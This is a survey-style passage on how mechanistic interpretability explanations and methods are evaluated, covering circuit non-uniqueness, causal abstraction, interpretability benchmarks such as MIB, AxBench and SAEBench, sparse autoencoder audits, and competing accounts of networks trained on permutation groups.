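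Overdetermination means that several causes are each sufficient for the same effect, as A and B are. It mainly affects causal methods, including ablation and the search for circuits. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions. This was easy in the toy network because the researcher knew which two components to force. In a large network, a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

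### The formal account

The same paper defines an interpretability task by three choices: a set of questions about the network with a weight for each (μ), a class of allowed explanations (ℰ), and a measure of error (D). The expected error of an explanation e is

L_μ(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(q(C), S_e(q))

C is the network together with its inputs, q(C) is the true answer to question q, and S_e(q) is the answer that follows from explanation e. If the questions are the five columns of the table above, weighted equally, L is 0.2 for A alone or B alone, 0 for both, and 0.7 for neither. A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the activations.

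Familiar scores fit this pattern. For a probe, the questions are about which property an input has, the allowed explanations are typically linear maps, and the error is the share of wrong labels. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when every interchange counts equally and each answer is either right or wrong.

A researcher might hope to get a unique explanation by asking less of it, but this cannot work if some allowed explanation is perfect. Let Z(μ) be the set of explanations that make no errors on the questions in μ, and let μ′ contain all of those questions and some more. Anything with a perfect record on the longer list also has a perfect record on the shorter one, so

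Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ)

If we remove some questions, every explanation that fit the answers to the full set still fits the rest, and explanations that a removed question had ruled out may become possible again. In the toy network, removing the four interventions brings back the explanations "A alone" and "B alone."

The argument fails when every allowed explanation makes mistakes. Suppose explanation A is wrong only on the first of two questions, and explanation B only on the second. They tie. If the researcher drops the first question, A becomes the only best explanation, but only because the question it got wrong no longer counts.

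Shrinking ℰ, the set of candidate explanations, can produce a unique answer even in the perfect case. A researcher who never considers B will find that A is the single best explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to report such restrictions as assumptions, so that readers don't mistake them for findings.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

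In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is by training networks small enough to let them list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's main strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, for a total of 45,543.

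In the second strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match their steps to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

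These totals make the problem look worse than it is, because some of the explanations hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit in another XOR network. In one labelling, a neuron computes "the inputs are not both on, or neither is on", and in another it computes "the inputs are not both on", which always has the same truth value. A researcher could tell the two labellings apart only by forcing earlier neurons into a combination that no input produces.

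Other differences between explanations are real. In the same network, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can serve as the one that detects whether at least one input is on. The toy example has the same redundancy, but nobody designed it into this network.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They conclude that the problem does not seem to disappear with scale. The result is weak evidence about large models, because they built those last layers with only three neurons each so that they could search them exhaustively.

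### Many circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about language models in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the Mary and John sentence, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each was 100% accurate with the rest of the network set to zero. Repeated searches with the penalty produced 20 circuits. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appeared in all of them.

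Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a unique mechanism, and it clearly counts against calling any one of these circuits "the" circuit. But the circuits have more in common than their small overlap suggests. The 11 shared connections alone were over 90% accurate. And when Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the network, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. In the toy network, B keeps working without A, but the two circuits here seem to depend on a small shared core, and the connections around it can vary a lot.

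Chen and colleagues reply that the core is not essential either. When they excluded three of its connections, their searches no longer found accurate circuits for the whole task, but found accurate circuits for each of the two word orders ("Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John") separately. Whether this rules out a core depends on whether the two word orders count as one task.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, conclude more reassuringly that circuits that look different can reflect the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, varying only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections specific to one group of words also worked on the others. A core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits'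 performance in all but the smallest model. The tests could detect a difference, since they did so in small transformers that used two separate rules. On this view, the search picks more or less arbitrarily among redundant connections, and the resulting circuits are interchangeable.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher with two different circuits needs to test whether they do the same thing, because a diagram or a count of shared connections can't show this.

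In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons in a group an intervention needs. He gave small language models two-step questions, such as one that requires working out "France" before answering "Paris". He could often make the model prefer the intermediate answer by copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

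This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. Finding two ways to disturb an answer is also easier than finding two ways to produce it. Activations from unrelated questions weakened the right answer too, so part of the effect is disruption, which is little evidence of where the model stores "France".

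### When the translation does the work

Explaining a network in terms of an algorithm also requires a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, offers a general theory of when such a translation is legitimate, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's inner workings. Researchers nearly always use linear translations, such as the directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), although the theory does not require them to be linear.

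Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces any desired output;
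- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after an intervention, and set the activations to values that make the network give that answer. The network then only outputs what the translation has already computed.

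Sutter and colleagues then showed that such translations can be learned. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names against Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using a version of the Mary and John task. Only the two largest models learned the task. With a non-linear translation, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, so this method fails a null test. On the largest model, the most complex translation had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A linear translation's accuracy rose with the model's own performance.

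The choice of translation also changed where a variable appeared to be. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. With linear translations, they could find each pair's result in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With non-linear translations, they could find it almost equally well in all three layers.

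The translation's accuracy was low, however, when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. The proof shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that a researcher can learn one that works on new inputs. Testing on new names is therefore a safeguard. Restricting the translation is another, though even a linear translation was sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

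DAS is a causal method, so by the division above it should mainly need richer questions, but this case shows that it also needs a restricted class of explanations. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an older debate, never settled, about how powerful a probe should be. They advise using linear translations where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

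### Realists, pragmatists and explanatory virtues

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a form of realism, the hope that researchers can find a network's one true algorithm. They argue that a trained network's internal steps already explain its behaviour, and that researchers can extract this explanation, which they call the ur-explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer.

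This distinction helps with the toy network. The A-only circuit gives the right outputs but leaves B at 0 when the real B equals X, so it is only behaviourally faithful. The distinction helps less when the explanation is more abstract than the network, because comparing the two then requires a translation. Sutter and colleagues have shown that the result of the comparison depends heavily on which translations a researcher allows.

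If several explanations remain, a researcher can choose among them by their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, develops a framework for this. An explanation must first be valid, which includes being causal and falsifiable. Among valid explanations, a researcher then has reason to prefer those with the virtues, because they are more likely to be true, other things being equal.

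Scientists do prefer simpler explanations, but simplicity is an unreliable guide to redundant networks. If the only evidence is the network's ordinary outputs, simplicity favours A alone or B alone over the complete circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different candidate. In a large trained network, two pathways are rarely exactly alike, so one explanation will usually be simpler. It is harder to show that the simpler explanation is more likely to be true, especially since training does not reward a network for having a mechanism without redundant parts.

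*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists that an explanation should be judged by its use, but adds that once the researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure, which explanation is best is objective. There is precedent in physics for accepting more than one account. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

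Uniqueness can still matter for some purposes. Someone who only wants to predict the toy network's output can use either small circuit. But if the output is harmful and an engineer removes A to prevent it, B will still produce it. The engineer therefore needs the same interventions as the realist, whatever either believes about true algorithms. Their disagreement affects practice mostly when two explanations agree on every question the engineer cares about, because the realist will then want to keep testing.

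### Refutable but not unique

A claim can be falsifiable even if the evidence for it also fits other explanations. Suppose circuits A and B both contribute to a model's output, and a faithfulness test shows that A alone is enough to produce it. The claim that A is enough could have failed this test. The claim that B plays no part is also falsifiable, and it is false. People who announce that they have found the circuit for a behaviour often mean both claims, but a faithfulness test supports only the first.

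McCormick (2026) gives a historical example in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, a paper about using machine learning to discover mechanisms from observational data. In the nineteenth century, many people believed that foul air caused disease. Bad smells did predict outbreaks, and sanitation often improved health, but both facts also fit the theory that germs were responsible. Deciding between the theories took new kinds of evidence that separated exposure to microbes from foul surroundings, because recording more outbreaks of the same kind would not have settled the question.

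Interpretability researchers can produce evidence that distinguishes two explanations by intervening on the model where the two predict different results. The right intervention may be hard to find, but the explanations are still falsifiable claims.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a more serious problem for falsifiability. Where its assumptions hold, the claim "under some translation, this network implements this algorithm" cannot be false, so we learn nothing about the network by confirming it. Researchers can make the claim refutable by specifying in advance the kind of translation and the accuracy it should reach on names that weren't used to fit it.

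When several explanations survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, or describing the set if it is too large to list. McCormick would have researchers also state what evidence would count against them. In the toy example, a researcher who had tested only faithfulness would report that A or B is sufficient and that the network may use both. The researcher would add that if forcing A to 1 while X is 0 changed the output to 1, that would rule out the explanation that the network uses only B.

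## Standard tasks, baselines and the risk of measuring the wrong thing

Most of the tests described so far evaluate one explanation at a time. With a benchmark, researchers instead compare methods by running them all on the same tasks and scoring the results in the same way. This is straightforward for image classifiers, because people have labelled the test images. Interpretability researchers have no such answer key, since nobody knows the true explanation of what a trained language model does. Some therefore build networks with a mechanism they chose themselves. Others set tasks on which a good explanation should make a measurable difference, such as finding a planted flaw. Many use proxies, which are scores for properties they expect good explanations to have.

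### Networks with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that moves or averages information between positions becomes an attention head.

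One of their programs outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x's. On "xacx" it first marks the x's, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer computes the marks, an attention head in the next layer averages them, and each result has its own direction in the residual stream. A researcher can run a circuit-finding method on this network and compare the circuit it finds with the program.

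Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable has its own direction, so there is no superposition, and Lindner and colleagues say the models are "not necessarily realistic". They tried to narrow the gap by training a projection that compresses a compiled network's variables into fewer dimensions. This dropped unnecessary variables and made the less important ones overlap, as earlier work on superposition would predict.

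Writing the programs takes time. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 of them, with their compiled weights, in *TracrBench*. They had hoped a language model would write most of them, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, and people had to write the rest.

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 networks that are closer to real ones than Tracr's compiled networks, because their weights were found by gradient descent. Researchers trained them to behave like Tracr's networks under interchange interventions, so each has a known circuit. The networks also have spare attention heads outside the circuit, which a poor method might mistake for part of it. An additional network contains a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

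### Planted flaws and the case for shared tasks

Stephen Casper, a machine-learning researcher who wants interpretability research to work more like engineering, thinks poor evaluation is a large part of why the field has produced so few competitive tools. When every paper uses its own test, researchers can choose one that makes their method look good. Judging a method by cherry-picked examples also rewards its best-case performance, while users need it to work in the average or worst case. Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. He found only four and judged that none of them connected its method to anything of practical value.

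He doesn't think quantitative evaluation is enough to solve this. An evaluation can be quantitative and test a falsifiable hypothesis, yet still be of little use to an engineer. He gives his own earlier work on clusters of neurons as an example, because it relied entirely on proxy measures. Another common mistake is to score a method on the quantity it was trained to optimise. "This SAE reconstructs 85% of the variance" is a testable claim, but even if it is true, it may not help anyone understand or repair a model.

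Casper prefers tests with a practical outcome. In 2023, he and his colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, each a hidden trigger that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. They then tried nine methods that generate images meant to reveal what a network responds to, and people used the images to pick the trigger from a list. Even the better methods led people to the right trigger less than half the time on average. Combining all nine worked best.

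Experimenters plant the trojans in this task, so they know the correct answers. The task resembles real debugging because a trigger may not occur in any test set, and people cannot find it by looking at the network's ordinary mistakes. However, a method that finds planted trojans may not find flaws that a network learned by itself during training.

### Finding circuits and variables

In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding circuits and methods for finding single variables. They used the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The first two tasks were already popular in interpretability research, and the team chose the other two because few interpretability researchers had studied them. Every input comes with fixed alternative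 inputs for patching, so researchers cannot choose the ones that suit their method.

The score for circuits starts from faithfulness, defined as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, N is the full network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full network has f = 1. Since a larger circuit can nearly always be more faithful, Mueller and colleagues ask each method for circuits of ten sizes and average over them. One of their two scores is

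CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the method's circuit when it may use a share k of the connections. Zero is the best score. If a circuit omits components that hold the right answer back, f can rise to, say, 1.3, and this counts as an error of 0.3. Their other score, the plain area under f, rewards such a circuit. The two scores serve different purposes, because someone explaining the whole mechanism needs the components that hold an answer back, while someone asking what makes the model succeed may not.

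Mueller and colleagues also ran the methods on a network with a known Mary and John circuit, built in the style of *InterpBench*. This let them directly measure how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, using AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (1 is best) | GPT-2 small: CMD (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD | Llama-3.1 8B: CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
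| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run |
| Attribution patching, slope averaged over several steps | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes, which compare activations without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The improved form of attribution patching did best overall across tasks and models. This is encouraging because the simpler form failed badly on McCann's small networks, although the tests differ in several ways.

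The methods ranked differently on the known circuit. Attribution patching and information flow routes could not be separated there, although they are far apart on the trained models. Patching each connection, which measures effects exactly, ranked below random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method did poorly because it is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time when several may work together. The columns also measure different things, since a method can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour without finding the connections that the designers put there, which is expected if many circuits fit the same behaviour.

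The benchmark tests claims about variables with interchange interventions. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, replacing the activation there with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction for the variable, did best overall. SAE features did no better than raw neurons. On the science questions, for example, researchers looked for where Gemma-2-2B represents the position of the right answer. Averaged over layers, interventions had the predicted effect 76% of the time with DAS, 63% with a learned selection of neurons, and 54% with a learned selection of SAE features.

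DAS, neurons and SAE features all scored between 31% and 33% when used to find the carry in Gemma-2-2B's addition. The people who set the task hypothesized that the model adds by carrying. If it doesn't, there is no carry to find, and we can't tell from the benchmark whether that is the reason for the scores or whether all three methods failed to find a carry that exists.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition in which entrants improved on both kinds of result. Combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects improved the results for circuits. Methods that used non-linear transformations did substantially better on variables.

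The second improvement is hard to interpret. Given Sutter and colleagues' results with non-linear translations, a higher score may reflect a more flexible translation rather than a better account of the model. The private test set for the Mary and John task gives some protection because it uses names absent from the public data. Running the winning methods on randomly initialised networks would be a more direct check.

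### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary classifiers

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to read those concepts from its activations, especially when there is little data to learn from. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet was happy. For each dataset, they picked the SAE features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the model's raw activations.

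With many SAEs and settings to choose from, a few will beat the baselines on any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and only then sees its test score. They asked whether adding SAE methods to the practitioner's options raised that score.

Adding SAE methods to the practitioner's options did not improve results. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE method on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than without the option. SAEs gave no consistent gain with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. For cases where some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, Kantamneni and colleagues compared single methods directly, and logistic regression on raw activations usually did best.

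The SAE feature that best detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" is therefore misleadingly broad.

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a small advantage for SAEs. The Anthropic researchers had used one dataset and taken each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Their baseline did the same with raw activations, which works poorly. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest activation for SAE features but used only the last token for their own baselines, SAEs did better on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% when they let the baselines learn which tokens matter.

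SAEs came closest to a real advantage on a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature seemed to classify some sentences more accurately than their labels did, and a vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. The feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but about equally accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. Logistic regression also helped identify the faulty labels.

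Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as a single data point, not a general verdict on SAEs. Classification is a proxy for usefulness, and a task with labelled examples favours methods that learn from labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related task in the same year.

### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for both reading and controlling a model. Its 500 concepts come from the published labels of SAE features in two Gemma models, and a language model wrote example texts for each concept. In the detection task, a method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the method has to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

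A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. A method therefore scores 0 if its output mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question.

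| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting the model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
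| Counting words | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means is about the simplest method of its kind. A researcher averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction. This method ranked at the top for detecting concepts and beat SAEs at steering, though prompting steered far better than either.

A classifier that only counts words, without looking at the model, scored 0.914 on detection, so much of the task seems to depend on vocabulary. Wu and colleagues note that this classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by a language model. Bad labels also account for much of the poor detection score for SAEs, which rose to 0.917 when the feature was chosen using examples instead of the published label, though this change did not improve steering.

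Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the original comparison was unfair to SAEs. They matched features to the tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each topic. They also required each feature to visibly affect the model's output, although this made little difference. On several topics, steering with the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

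This supports the view that bad labels had hidden some of what SAE features can do. It doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and the new ones seem to be easier. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, and LoRA might have too. The result is also weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, because only the best features were selected. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and think it is more useful for checking what a feature does than for controlling a product.

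They also found that the language model serving as judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to answers that were plainly about the concept. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher scores than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

### A score that ranked perfection below the competition

For most of the history of SAEs, researchers have compared them using a proxy, which is how well they reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, explain why this is not enough. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, without explaining anything. Pressure to use few features also causes "absorption", in which a feature for words that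 start with S, for example, fails to activate on an arbitrary 5% of them because more specific features activate instead.

They therefore scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. The rankings on these metrics often differed from the ranking by reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. As dictionaries grew, most other designs became worse at keeping concepts separate, even though their reconstructions improved.

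Two of those five metrics turned out to be faulty. In the first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), a researcher trains a probe for profession on data in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe picks up both. The researcher then zeroes the N SAE features most related to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the features most important for one class and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse.

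Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, audited these metrics and four others in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With N = 50, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for a single comparison to distinguish them reliably.

Chanin then tracked SAEs through training. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Even at the standard setting of N = 10, SCR fell for two of four SAEs. He takes this as a clear sign that the metrics are bad, but his conclusion assumes that training improves the qualities they are meant to measure. That assumption is likely but not certain to be true, since bigger dictionaries can reconstruct better but separate concepts worse.

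His test on artificial data avoids this assumption. He trained 35 SAEs, each with room for 4,096 features, on activations made from 16,384 known features. He also built a perfect SAE by giving it 4,096 of the true features and their exact activations. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one. Across the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and how well their dictionaries matched the true features was 0.65 at N = 10 and −0.64 at N = 500. For TPP, it was −0.03 at the standard setting.

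Artificial features may not resemble those of a language model, and when Chanin varied the artificial data, the correlation for SCR ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. SCR may therefore work in some conditions, but a researcher studying a real model cannot tell whether those conditions hold. Chanin recommends that people stop using both metrics. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on the other three metrics, so the main result of SAEBench still has support, though less than before.

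The most reliable metric in the audit was a version of probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the original five. Even this metric was less reliable for close comparisons. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four with any confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different SAE scored best in each round of training. Researchers who propose a new SAE usually claim a small improvement of this kind, and in a single run one SAE would often have scored best by chance.

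### When the score becomes the goal

These faults matter more once people start working towards a score. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) complain that AI researchers often equate rigour with testing on many benchmarks against many competitors, without requiring evidence that the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that "a benchmark is a claim" about what matters to a field, and that repeatedly studying the same tasks can produce progress confined to those tasks.

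SAEs may already be an example. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The designs' inventors had justified most of them by citing better reconstruction. Later designs were slightly better for classification, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of competition to improve reconstruction, the proxy, had produced little measurable gain on classification, a task somebody might care about.

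A score can also favour methods that resemble the scoring procedure. In MIB, researchers score a circuit by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from the alternative inputs. Methods that used the same replacements in their search did better than methods that used averages, as Mueller and colleagues had expected. That advantage is reasonable if the replacements are the right ones, but the benchmark cannot be used to test whether they are.

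Defenders of benchmarks have some good replies. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test examples, and unfamiliar tasks make it harder to specialise. Chanin's audit adds checks that anyone can run on a metric before trusting it: the metric should be stable across seeds, improve with training, distinguish different SAEs, rank them consistently when minor settings change, and agree with the truth where it is known. His audit was possible because SAEBench is public and many people use the same metrics. If every paper had used its own test, the faults would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

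These remedies do less to address the complaint that easily scored tasks displace important ones, since a private test set with new names is still a test about names. Most of the tasks above start from a concept or algorithm already written down, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics cover a small part of what a language model represents. This suits probes and difference in means, which need labelled examples. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal something nobody thought to label, which a benchmark built from labels does not measure. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

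The trojan experiment comes closer to testing discovery, because the experimenters hid the answer from the people using the methods. But the participants chose from a list that contained the right trigger, and somebody auditing a real model has no such list.

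## Replication, review and shared standards of evidence

Benchmarks rank methods, but they seldom show whether a particular published explanation is right. Reviewers have to judge that before publication, and other researchers can check it afterwards. In the best-documented case of such checking, two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of how certain networks work, even though the networks were small enough for researchers to test on every possible input.

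### Two accounts of one small network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and this one S₅. The network, which has one hidden layer, receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output the combined one, ab.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that such networks multiply matrices. A branch of mathematics called representation theory assigns each rearrangement a matrix ρ, in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer c by

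score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

They had four kinds of evidence. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The same two sets made up almost all of the weights that encode the inputs. In the main group of hidden neurons, 88% of the variance matched entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab), although the product ρ(ab) contributed only 11 points of that. Removing the larger set's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. The same pattern appeared in networks trained on six other groups.

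In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They confirmed that the weights were concentrated on particular representations, but found no sign that the network looked up or multiplied matrices. The one exception was a simple one-by-one matrix that records whether a rearrangement is even or odd. They concluded that the neurons respond to cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move a given card to a given place.

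Suppose a neuron helps to determine whether two successive rearrangements of five cards move the top card to the bottom. The first moves the top card to some place k, and the second moves the card in some place m to the bottom, so the top card reaches the bottom exactly when k = m. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron's input is in effect the value for k minus the value for m. This input is zero exactly when the top card reaches the bottom. Because the neuron also turns negative inputs into zero, a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

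Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits the coset account. Two rearrangements that share many cosets also tend to have a high trace in the formula above, so the output scores would follow the formula even if the network never multiplied a matrix. They trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and found that over 99% of the neurons were concentrated on cosets to some degree. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. They then intervened on the networks, for example by swapping the weights for the two inputs, and the results agreed with the coset account.

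### The third account

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier papers had described single neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. In one of the two most commonly learned representations of S₅, the network has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the cards swaps these vectors among themselves. Neurons built from such vectors have both properties that the earlier papers reported. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function with both properties must have this form.

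Their account explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled the team. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors. The common representation needs at least five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy.

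1. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They calculate by how much its score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. If the explanation has the symmetry they describe, this margin is the same for all inputs, so they need to run the idealised network only once.
3. They calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
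4. They count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of these.
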